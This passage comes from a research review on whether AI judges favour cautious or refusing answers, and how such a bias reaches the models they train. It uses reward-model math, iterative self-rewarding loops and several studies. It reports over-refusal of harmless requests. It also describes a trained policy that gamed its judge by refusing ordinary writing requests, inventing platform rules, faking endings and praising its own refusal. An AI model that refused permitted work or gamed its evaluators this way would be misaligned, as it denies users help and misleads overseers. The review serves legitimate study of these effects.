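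Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning turned off had the largest apparent bias, at −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear tendency to reject proposals (+0.04). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the usual test (−0.08), but tended to *accept* proposals (+0.42) once the wording and order were balanced. Claude Sonnet 5 also tended to accept them.

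The London group tested different models from these, and Huang included no pretrained ones, so the bias in Llama 3.1's chat version could still be a real tendency to reject. But *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers an earlier generation of models, also found that models favored "no" whether the word meant agreement or disagreement. In English, turning a neutral A/B question into a yes/no question raised the number of answers corresponding to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

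For preference labeling, a habit of answering "no" matters mainly when a judge checks criteria one at a time. It would make the judge stricter if the criterion is "Is this answer acceptable?" and more permissive if it is "Is this answer harmful?" When the judge chooses between answers marked A and B, it doesn't answer "yes" or "no". The bias toward inaction is more relevant here, since an assistant that refuses is declining to act. But a judge compares two finished texts and isn't deciding whether to act itself, so it would take a separate experiment to show that the same bias affects its labels.

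### Caution before any safety training

Models can refuse harmful requests before anyone has trained them to. Researchers formatted 100 harmful requests as conversations between a user and an assistant, and gave them to small open models from the Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and original LLaMA families. The pretrained versions refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. A refusal is a likely continuation when the text shows someone asking an assistant for help with a crime.

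In the Qwen and Gemma models, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed in the pretrained versions. The researchers found a direction in each chat model's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing that direction from the pretrained version almost eliminated its refusals, and adding it made that version refuse harmless requests.

Some of this may be inherited too, because a pretrained model could pick up refusals from safety-tuned models without anyone using those models as labelers. The pretraining text for recent models includes conversations with ChatGPT and similar assistants that people have posted online, and some developers add text written by their own earlier models. The original LLaMA is a useful check because its pretraining text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half the requests, but in short, blunt replies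 that often claimed it didn't understand or couldn't help, while its chat version gave long, moralising refusals.

This suggests that models can learn to refuse in pretraining and learn to give moral reasons for refusing in post-training. GPT-4o was more lenient than users only toward ethical refusals, so its leniency might also come from post-training. This is speculative, because refusing a request is different from preferring someone else's refusal, and nobody seems to have tested how these pretrained models judge refusals.

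Work on other biases suggests a larger role for pretraining than the London study does. Researchers studying 32 cognitive biases took models with different patterns of bias and fine-tuned each on the instruction data originally used for another. They concluded that pretraining was the main source of the biases and that instruction data and chance variation in training only modified them. The same swap would be a good test for caution. Post-training would be the likely cause if the preference for refusals followed the instruction data to another pretrained model, and pretraining would be if the preference stayed with the original pretrained model.

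*Constitutional AI* shows that policies can become excessively cautious without a safety-tuned labeler. Its main labeler was a pretrained model, yet the policies that Bai and colleagues trained for too long sometimes answered harmful requests too harshly and fell back on stock reassurances. Training hard against a reward model is known to have this effect. If a phrase earns a slightly higher score, the policy learns to use it everywhere, even where it doesn't help.

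The labeler in that experiment could have favoured such phrases for reasons unrelated to its training. It worked from principles that called for harmless and ethical responses, and the policy had already learned from rewritten answers that moralised, so the labeler had plenty of moralising text to choose from. Bai and colleagues didn't run the same training with a safety-tuned labeler, which might have made the problem better or worse. Their experience does mean that moralising by a policy isn't evidence that its labeler prefers moralising responses.

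### When a judge declines to judge

Safety training can also stop a judge from giving labels at all. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through both their websites and their APIs. Judges then decided which of the two responses was more heavily moderated. The researchers had planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, but it blocked every attempt, citing safety reasons, so they used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The block may have come from a filter on Google's service rather than from the model itself.

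A complete failure like this is obvious, and the researchers could replace the judge. A judge that declines only some of the time is easier to overlook. Skipping pairs at random would only make the dataset smaller, but a judge is most likely to decline when an answer contains explicit material. In a pair that sets a refusal against a full answer, that material is always in the full answer.

In an invented example, 200 such pairs are about medical questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. People prefer the full answer in 160 pairs and the refusal in 40. The judge agrees with people whenever it gives a verdict, but it declines to label half of the 160 pairs because the best answers are also the most explicit. It also declines a tenth of the 40. That leaves 80 labels in favour of full answers and 36 in favour of refusals. Refusals are therefore preferred in 31% of the labeled pairs, compared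 with 20% of all 200, even though none of the judge's verdicts was biased.

The way the developer handles missing verdicts can make this much worse. Some systems have the judge score answers one at a time, and a simple program might record a zero when it can't find a number in the judge's reply. If that happened here, the full answer would lose in all 84 pairs that have no verdict, and refusals would win 120 of the 200 pairs, or 60%. A policy trained on these labels would learn to refuse harmless medical questions.

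Missing labels can also make a policy less cautious. If the requests are harmful and people rightly prefer the refusal, the judge may decline to label the pairs where the other answer is most dangerous. Dropping those pairs removes the clearest examples of when to refuse. A developer can't predict the direction of the error without knowing which pairs are missing, so recording the request and both answers whenever the judge declines, and having people label a sample, would help.

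### An experiment that would isolate the cause

To find out whether safety training causes the preference, researchers could train several judges from one pretrained model and vary only the safety training. They would first give every copy the same instruction tuning, using data that people had checked by hand for refusals. Checking by hand would avoid the problem with automatic filtering in Ko and colleagues' comparison. The pretrained model should come from a developer that publishes its pretraining text, so that the researchers can count the refusals in it.

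One copy would then learn to refuse harmful requests with a moral reason, another to refuse them without giving a reason, and a third to give safe partial help instead. A fourth would learn to refuse both harmful requests and some harmless ones. A control copy would get the same number of extra examples, but these would be ordinary answers to ordinary requests, because any additional training might change how a model judges. For each kind of training, the researchers would make several copies with different random seeds and different numbers of safety examples.

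People and all the copies would label the same pairs, each with a refusal and an attempted answer. The requests would range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Each copy would judge every pair under three separate instructions: choose the better answer, the more helpful one, and the less harmful one. Pairs without refusals would show whether safety training had affected a copy's general ability to judge. The researchers would use the probabilities of "A" and "B" as labels so that none were missing, and would separately record how often each copy declined to choose when it could write freely.

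The result could then be split into two parts:

bias of the safety-tuned judge = (safety-tuned − control) + (control − people)

Each term is the share of pairs in which that judge, or the people, chose the refusal. Suppose people choose it in 10% of the pairs with harmless requests, the control copy in 14% and a safety-tuned copy in 26%. The safety-tuned copy then has a bias of 16 percentage points, and its safety training caused 12 of them. The control copy has the other 4 too, so they must come from pretraining, the judging instructions or the instruction tuning that all the copies shared.

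If safety training is the cause, the 12-point part should grow with the number of safety examples. It should also appear on harmless requests that the safety training never covered, because a copy that favours refusals only on requests it has learned to refuse may just be applying a sensible policy. Comparing the copies would show which kinds of safety training to avoid in a labeler. For instance, the copy trained to give safe partial help might favour refusals no more than the control.

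The experiment does not require a large laboratory, since Ko and colleagues tuned their 8-billion-parameter models on eight graphics processors. The main uncertainty would be whether the result holds for the much larger models that developers use as labelers, so the experiment should include at least two model sizes from the same family.

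## How a judge's preference passes into the model it trains

A judge's bias toward caution affects users only if policies pick it up from the judge's labels. The mathematics of one round of training shows how that could happen, but also that a judge can be much more lenient toward refusals than users are and still train a policy to refuse less often. In experiments, policies pick up what their judges favour. It is less clear whether this includes a preference for refusing, because the experiments either measured something else or produced refusals mixed with other tricks.

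### From verdicts to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of paired comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a reward r, and the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance. Rearranging the formula shows that the logarithm of the win/loss ratio equals the difference in reward:

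ln(A's wins / A's losses) = r(A) − r(B)

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) explains how a reward model learns these numbers. For each labeled pair, training raises the probability that the reward model gives to the labeled winner. Suppose refusals win 31 comparisons against ordinary answers and lose 50, which is roughly how GPT-4o judged them in Pasch's Chatbot Arena data, excluding ties. The reward model fits these labels best when it gives refusals a 31 in 81 chance of winning. To do so, it scores a refusal 0.48 below an ordinary answer, since ln(31/50) = −0.48. Training on users' votes, with 8 wins for every 51 losses, would put the refusal 1.85 below.

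Soft labels work in the same way. A label of 0.60 in favour of a refusal moves the difference in reward toward ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. *Constitutional AI* clamped its labels between 40 and 60 percent, so that was the largest difference a comparison could train toward. Without a clamp, if the judge assigns the refusal a probability of 1, training keeps widening the gap between the two rewards.

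### From rewards to refusals

The policy then learns to write answers with high rewards, but most recipes also penalise it for moving away from the model it started as. Otherwise it could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. The policy maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it. The KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers, measures how far apart the two models are. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

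This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes

β · ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π* itself. Direct preference optimization is designed to reach the same solution.

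For a request with just two possible responses, a refusal and an ordinary answer, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

new odds of refusing = old odds × exp((r(refusal) − r(answer))/β)

The Bradley–Terry model gives the difference in reward as ln(wins/losses), so

new odds of refusing = old odds × (wins/losses)^(1/β)

One round of training multiplies the odds of a refusal by the judge's win/loss ratio for refusals, raised to the power 1/β.

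Suppose a model refuses 20% of requests before training, so its odds of refusing are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and let β = 1. Multiplying these odds by the users' ratio, 8/51 or 0.16, reduces them to about 0.04, a refusal rate of 3.8%. Multiplying them by GPT-4o's ratio, 31/50 or 0.62, reduces them to 0.155, a refusal rate of 13.4%. The table also includes Llama 3 70B, a weaker penalty, and a version that counts each tie as half a win and half a loss.

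| Who labels | Wins/losses for ethical refusals | Refusal rate after training, β = 1 | Same, β = 0.5 | Same, β = 1, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.16 | 3.8% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 13.4% | 8.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.47 | 10.4% | 5.1% | 11.6% |

The refusal rate falls from 20% in every case. GPT-4o's labels leave the policy refusing three and a half times as often as users' labels would (or about one and a half times as often if ties count as half), so a biased judge of this kind only slows the fall in refusals. Refusals rise only if the ratio exceeds 1, meaning the judge prefers the refusal more often than not.

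*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of how language models decline to answer, describes how preference training can undo excessive refusal that a model learned earlier, but can also cause it if the reward model puts too much weight on safety.

### What an average ratio can hide

A judge's ratio of refusal wins to answer wins varies by request. Suppose it is 0.4 on four-fifths of requests and 3 on the remaining fifth. Refusals would then win 38% of the judge's decided comparisons overall, the same share as with GPT-4o.

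With β = 1 and a starting refusal rate of 20% on every request, the trained policy refuses 9% of the time on the larger group and 43% on the smaller one, which makes up a fifth of requests. The overall refusal rate falls to 16%, and a developer who looked only at that number would conclude that training had reduced caution, even though the refusal rate on the smaller group had more than doubled.

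A weaker penalty widens the gap between the two groups' refusal rates. With β = 0.1, the value that Sharma and colleagues used in a small simulation, the win/loss ratio is raised to the tenth power. The policy almost never refuses in the larger group and almost always refuses in the smaller one. Its overall refusal rate returns to its starting value of 20%, although its behavior has changed on nearly every request.

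Whether this is a problem depends on the requests in the smaller group. If they are harmful, the policy has learned what its developer wanted. Zheng and colleagues found judges that favour caution on harmful requests, as did Ko and colleagues. The important cases for the hypothesis are harmless requests on which a judge prefers the refusal more often than not. Pasch's averages can't show how many of these there are.

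### How real training differs from the formula

The example assumes that all refusals are equally good and that all ordinary answers are equally good. In practice, a reward model also scores length, accuracy and tone, so a policy can raise its reward by refusing more politely instead of refusing less. Pasch's ratios include some comparisons between two refusals, but the formula requires comparisons between refusals and ordinary answers. The ratios also come from requests that some model had refused, so they may not apply to the rest of a training set. Many developers mix AI labels with human ones, which would bring the combined ratio closer to the human ratio.

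Setting β = 1 gives the KL penalty a large weight. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues weighted the reward by 0.95 and the KL divergence by 0.05, which corresponds to a β of about 0.053 and a power of 19. At that power, GPT-4o's labels and users' labels would both bring refusals close to zero if training reached the optimum. The size of a judge's bias would then hardly matter on requests where people and the judge prefer the same response, but it would matter a great deal where they disagree.

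Developers rarely train until they reach the optimum, though. Lee and colleagues picked four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare each one's answers with the starting model's, and read a dozen examples themselves before choosing a checkpoint. The result therefore depends on when training stops. A judge's preferences can also affect which checkpoint is chosen, since a cautious judge could pick the most cautious one even if the labels had come from people.

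Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can also turn a judge's faint preference for refusals into a strong training signal when the answers are otherwise similar. The model being trained writes several answers to one request, often eight, and the judge scores them all. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are refusals that score 7.1 and the other six score 7.0, the refusals are reinforced as strongly as if they had scored 9 and the others 2. Real scores also vary for other reasons, which weakens the effect.

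The policy also has to produce a refusal before the judge can reward it. If the policy refuses a request once in a thousand tries, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight responses will contain a refusal. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this limit with a simulation in which a weak student learns from labels on its own choices among 100 options. Although the labels are correct, the student still performs well below a stronger teacher because it seldom tries the best options. A cautious judge should therefore have the most influence on requests that the policy already sometimes refuses.

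### Policies that people rate as more harmless

In their experiment on harmless dialogue, Lee and colleagues trained two policies on the same pairs of responses, one with AI labels and the other with human labels. Human raters then judged each policy's answers one at a time. They marked 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. Longer answers didn't explain the gap, since adjusting for length widened it slightly, to 78% and 91%.

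This is close to the right design for testing whether AI labels teach more caution than human labels, because little else differed between the two policies. However, the harmless rate is the wrong measure of caution. A policy that refused every request would score close to 100%, and so would one that answered every request safely and usefully. The 12-point difference could reflect more refusals, better answers or both.

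On pairs held back from training, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with people's preferences 72.1% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels agreed 69.7% of the time. Yet people rated the policy produced with the AI labels as safer. This is weak evidence that the AI labeler favoured evasive responses more than people did. The same result would occur if the AI labels were more consistent about harm, while people sometimes preferred a harmful answer because it was helpful.

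Even if refusals explained the whole gap, safety training would be an unlikely cause. The labeler had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and one of the worked examples in its prompt favoured evasion. A much better test would use a safety-tuned labeler with a neutral prompt and count how often two policies like these refuse harmless requests.

### Better in comparisons, less satisfying to read

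In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent trained a 13-billion-parameter model on labels from ChatGPT, a safety-tuned assistant, for 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. Human evaluators then compared the trained model's answers to 240 new Chinese prompts with the starting model's, and judged whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and actually helpful.

The trained model had a win ratio of 58.13% against the starting model, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.92% to 58.33%. The drop equals 11 of the 240 prompts. With more training, the share fell to 54.58%.

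Li and colleagues attribute the drop to ChatGPT's preference for detailed, well-presented answers, which it often scored highly even when they were wrong. Its labels agreed with human checks on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. The policy learned to explain more, and some of the added explanation was false. When the researchers had ChatGPT check answers against known solutions before ranking them, and added training on harmful prompts, satisfaction rose to 65%.

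The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every category. Satisfaction with mathematics answers didn't change, though the labels there were poor, while satisfaction with classification and extraction answers fell by 15 points each. With about 20 prompts per category, chance could account for much of these differences.

The drop isn't evidence of over-refusal, because the reported problem was incorrect answers, and satisfaction with answers to safety prompts rose from 90% to 95%, probably a difference of one prompt. The study shows a judge's preference passing into the model it trains and looking like an improvement in head-to-head comparisons. A preference for warnings could pass on in the same way, and a win rate alone wouldn't reveal it.

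The extra training on harmful prompts also shows how caution can enter before a judge compares two answers. GPT-4 read the model's responses to potentially harmful prompts and flagged the harmful ones. The model then rewrote each flagged response to be harmless, and the rewrite became the preferred response in a new pair. Human checks found that GPT-4 was about 88% accurate at recognising harmful responses. Whenever it wrongly flagged a harmless response, the new pair would teach the policy to replace an acceptable answer with a more cautious one.

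### A policy that refused harmless requests

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as a "gold-standard" judge to score answers from 0 to 9. Small Qwen3 judges learned from it, some giving a score straight away and others first learning to imitate its written reasoning. The small judges then trained policies, which the gold-standard judge also scored.

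Policies trained by judges that didn't reason eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. Policies trained by a reasoning judge got high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained by a 4-billion-parameter judge, and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary writing requests.

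The answers followed a fixed pattern. The policy declined the request, saying a platform rule prohibited it, then invented such a rule. It also inserted text that made the answer appear to have ended, followed by an assessment praising the refusal as correct.

This worked on another judge too. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and about three points behind OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 also labeled preference pairs for Olmo 3, so a judge that developers use in real training gave these refusals high scores.

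A weakness in gpt-oss-120b evidently passed through two stages of training. The small judge learned it from gpt-oss-120b, and the policy learned to exploit it without being trained on gpt-oss-120b's own scores. The small judge's access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning seems to have been essential. When the researchers trained small reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's scores alone, the policies no longer fooled gpt-oss-120b.

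Even so, the result doesn't show that either large judge prefers refusals. The answers combined a refusal with an invented rule, a false ending and self-praise, and any of these could have raised the score. In one judgment that the paper reproduces, gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule as real and reasoned that a refusal was therefore correct. That looks more like deference to rules than a preference for refusing. Safety training might well encourage such deference, but so might training to put a platform's instructions ahead of a user's.

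Another version of the experiment adds to the doubt. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained by a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing, slightly more than the refusing policy. The researchers list its main tricks as false endings, self-praise and invented requirements that its own answer met, and they don't include refusing. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics, this policy scored 86.2%, while the refusing policy scored 39.1%. Refusing was therefore unnecessary for a high score, and it seems to have worked poorly on more technical tasks.

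The formula for one round of training doesn't describe these runs, because by default the researchers used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at zero, the best policy gives whichever answer scores highest, however strange. Adding a penalty might not have helped, since it didn't stop policies trained with a non-reasoning judge from gaming their scores. Chance also played a part. gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, as if the policies had happened to find something that worked, and policies that started from two Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard.

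To find out how much the refusals contributed, researchers could have the same judges score each element separately: a plain refusal of a harmless request, the refusal with an invented rule, and an ordinary answer with the false ending and the self-praise. If the plain refusal scored poorly, the judges would have been vulnerable to manipulation but not generally inclined toward caution.

A judge's agreement with a trusted standard is a poor guide to how the policy it trains will behave. The 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect), yet gpt-oss-120b gave the policies it trained low scores. Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal with summaries. Of two reward models, the one that agreed less with people produced the policy that people preferred.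 A judge could therefore look no more cautious than people on a fixed set of answers and still train a cautious policy, because the policy will write answers that weren't in the set.

### Caution that doesn't come from the verdicts

A policy can also become cautious by copying. Before preference training, developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by a stronger assistant, and the model can learn to imitate any refusals among them. Sharma and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers and then training on GPT-4's labels, for every base model they tried. If imitation affects refusals as strongly as it affected general quality, much of the caution in models fine-tuned on a stronger assistant's answers may come from those answers. Ko and colleagues' conventional assistant learned from both copied answers and rated pairs, so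 its refusals can't be attributed to the ratings alone. To isolate the effect of labels, an experiment would have to give every policy the same initial fine-tuning.

Labels might pass on caution even when no answer contains a refusal or warning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented words, and had a judge with a favourite animal score them. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the model's preference shifted measurably toward that animal, though the answers it gave when asked hardly changed. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that labels recording only which number sequence won could also pass on a judge's favourite animal.

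Both studies are weak analogies for ordinary labeling. Their scores came from the probability the judge assigned to each text, not from the judge's rating of its quality. Kim and Choi also detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, as is usually the case when a commercial assistant labels data for an open model.

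## Whether caution grows over successive rounds of training

A model may go through several rounds of preference training, and it may later label the answers used to train its successor. If each round pushes the model slightly toward caution, the effect could grow, level off or fade. No one appears to have measured which happens. Experiments with other traits suggest that growth is most likely when each round continues from the last trained model instead of starting afresh. Deployed models seem to refuse harmless requests less often than they did in 2023, which counts against unchecked growth.

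### A fixed judge and a policy that keeps training

One round of training multiplies the policy's odds of refusing by the judge's win/loss ratio for refusals, raised to the power 1/β. If the next round starts from the trained policy and penalizes KL divergence from it, that round multiplies the odds by the same factor again.

Suppose a judge prefers the cautious answer 60 to 40 on one kind of prompt, β is 1, and the policy starts by refusing 20% of these prompts. Its odds of refusing therefore start at 0.25, and each round multiplies them by 60/40, or 1.5. The table also shows a judge with the opposite preference.

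| Judge's preference on these prompts | Refusal rate at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer, 60 to 40 | 20% | 27% | 36% | 46% |
| Ordinary answer, 60 to 40 | 20% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

After ten rounds with the cautious judge, the policy would refuse 94% of these prompts, even though the judge never changed. If a judge preferred refusals on one kind of prompt and compliance on another, its policy would drift toward refusing almost all prompts of the first kind and almost none of the second.

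This growth depends on the reference model, which the KL penalty keeps the policy close to. Lambert writes that developers most often use the instruction-tuned model, but that they can also use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the formula has the same solution in every round, and the refusal rate stays at 27% however often training repeats. If each round instead uses the previous round's model as the reference, three rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round with a weaker penalty, β = 1/3.

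### When the trained model becomes the next judge

The judge's own caution can change too if each trained model labels the answers for the next one. A simple recursion illustrates what could happen:

c(t+1) = a + g·c(t)

Here c(t) is the judge's bias toward caution in round t, in percentage points. The number a is the caution that other sources, such as the labeling prompt, human data or pretraining text, add in every round. The number g is the share of the judge's bias that reaches the next judge. Real training may not follow this linear relationship.

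When g is between 0 and 1, the bias settles at the level c that another round would leave unchanged, so c = a + g·c, which gives c = a/(1−g). When g is greater than 1 and a is positive, each increase is larger than the last, and the bias grows until the judge picks the cautious answer every time. The numbers in this table are invented.

| a | g | First judge | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
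|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 12 | 17.2 | 22.9 | 29.2 | no limit |

In the middle row, the first judge is unbiased, but its successors grow more cautious even though each passes on only half its bias. An increase over two or three rounds is therefore poor evidence of runaway growth. The size of each increase is more informative, since it shrinks from 4 to 2 to 1 in that row but keeps growing in the last one.

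Researchers could estimate g by running two chains of training that differ only in the first judge. Suppose the first judges have biases of 12 and 4 points, and the policies they train have biases of 10 and 6 when they act as judges themselves. The estimate is then (10 − 6)/(12 − 4) = 0.5, and a cancels out because it is the same in both chains.

For g to be large, the policy has to learn the judge's preference, and its new habits then have to appear in its own verdicts. Results on the second step are mixed. Behaviour and verdicts changed together in Ko and colleagues' judges, but not in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study of stories.

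### Models that score their own answers

The closest experiments to this loop use a single model as both policy and judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written conversations and on examples of how to judge an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. The trained model then repeated the process once, starting from its latest weights.

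Across the three versions of the model, agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, but overall agreement can improve while one bias grows. Answer length shows how fast a tendency can grow in such a loop. The average length on a standard set of prompts rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552, so the second increase was more than twice the first.

Those lengths would give a g of about 2.2 in the recursion. That estimate isn't sound, because the second round of DPO used 6,942 pairs and the first only 3,964. Each round also continued training the previous round's model, so a judge with a constant preference for length could have produced steady growth by itself.

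Yuan and colleagues didn't measure refusals or warnings, and they list safety evaluation as future work. They also used Llama 2-Chat to write the new prompts and Claude 2 to compare checkpoints and help decide when to stop training. A cautious outside model could affect the result at either point without scoring any training pairs.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a weakness of this method is that it doesn't train the judge directly. If the judge stops improving, the policy can learn to exploit its errors. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore also has the model assess its own judgments, and trains it on the better ones. This improved Llama 3 8B Instruct's agreement with both human judges and GPT-4, though the model had already been trained as an assistant.

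The researchers also had to add a length control to stop the answers from growing ever longer. In the recursion, a correction like this lowers *a*. But they could only add it because they had noticed the problem. A growing tendency to refuse would go uncorrected if nobody counted refusals.

A mathematical study, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), uses a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to an answer. With this reward and β = 1, the one-round formula squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to one, which makes already common answers more common.

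With this reward, how a model words its refusals could matter more than how often it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the time, always in the same words, and spreads the other 80% evenly over 1,000 different full answers, so that each has a probability of 0.08%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises the refusal's probability to 98%. If the model had only one full answer, with a probability of 80%, the refusal's probability would instead fall to 6%.

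This is an extreme case of a judge favouring familiar text, and it probably exaggerates the danger from judges that write out a verdict. A reward based on probability favours short answers because every extra token lowers the answer's total probability. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, where the judge followed written criteria, answers became longer.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied arithmetic training in which a model's reward depended on its own answers. Errors in the reward accumulated during training, and wrong answers increasingly received credit. The problem grew worse the more the model's attempts agreed on a mistake. A model that nearly always refused some harmless request might reinforce its refusal in the same way, though the experiment didn't test refusals.

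### Overrating without any training

A judge's bias can also appear to grow even if its weights don't change. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences into English, then criticise and revise their own translations up to ten times. A model kept a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score. The researchers defined self-bias as the model's score minus a more trustworthy one, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

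A graduate student provided the reference scores for 50 translations from Yoruba. Over ten revisions, self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. In a separate comparison using automatic scores, the self-bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after the fifth revision, while that of the two smaller Llama 2 models kept rising.

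These increases can occur even if the models don't become more biased judges. A model that keeps the version it scores highest will tend to keep versions it overrates, and its mistakes can be more extreme when it has more versions to choose from. When Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B pick the best of several translations, its self-bias rose from 8.75 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32. The judge was the same throughout, so this result doesn't provide an estimate of g.

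Repeated training could exaggerate caution, because a judge that slightly overrates refusals will do more damage when it picks the best of 32 answers than when it compares two. In the translation experiment, when the models got feedback from a more accurate outside judge that could see a correct translation, their self-bias was lower and their translations improved.

In the same study, Gemini declined to give feedback on 7 of 100 sentences because they touched on sensitive topics. Its success rate was 93% in both the first and fifth rounds. With no training between rounds, there was little reason to expect a change.

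### Traits that pass from one model to the next

Other experiments come closer to the recursion by training each model on data from an earlier one. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on the answers, then had the three large models judge the resulting student models. A judge often favoured the student trained on that judge's answers.

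The study's leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, then averages this excess over the two judges. If GPT-4o gave its student 60% of wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's rate would be 20% higher than that. Gemini's excess for its own student would be the same, so the leakage score would be 20%.

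| How the student learned (GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, Mistral 7B as student) | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the large model's answers | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers by an earlier student, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuning on answers by an earlier student, different prompts | 22.3% |
| DPO on the large model's preference labels | 5.2% |

The judges' favouritism kept 82% to 94% of its original strength through a second generation of copying. If caution behaved the same way, it would fade slowly unless something else reinforced it. But the second generation copied answers, and copying had a much stronger effect than labels did. Labels produced a score of only 5.2%, and nobody tested whether that survives another round.

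The leakage score also measures only how far two judges disagree, so it wouldn't detect a cautious style that both favoured. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could share such a preference even though their scores as a pair were only −0.1% and 1.7% for the two student models. Li and colleagues didn't measure refusals, but they found that much of the favouritism came from presentation. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

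In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or a mystical tone. They then trained each new model on the outputs of the one before, over many generations. GPT-4o mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

When each cycle restarted from the original model and used ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough training examples, the mystical tone persisted for at least 20 cycles without getting stronger. In a version that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also hard to reproduce, and one case of increasing optimism did not recur in any of ten repetitions that changed only the random seed.

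Results differed with DPO, where each pair used the latest model's answer as the preferred response and the original model's answer as the rejected one. Traits could grow over many cycles, sometimes to an extreme level, if each cycle continued from the last trained model. When each cycle restarted from the original model, growth mostly disappeared, and in the one exception it stopped after the second cycle. The formula for a fixed judge predicts this difference, because the reference model changed between cycles in the continuing runs but stayed the same in the restarted ones.

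When traits grew, continued DPO also damaged the text less than the other methods. Optimistic models trained by ordinary fine-tuning ended up writing little except emojis, which a developer would notice at once. With DPO, sentences became very short, but the answers mostly stayed coherent. A model that had gradually become more cautious might look just as normal.

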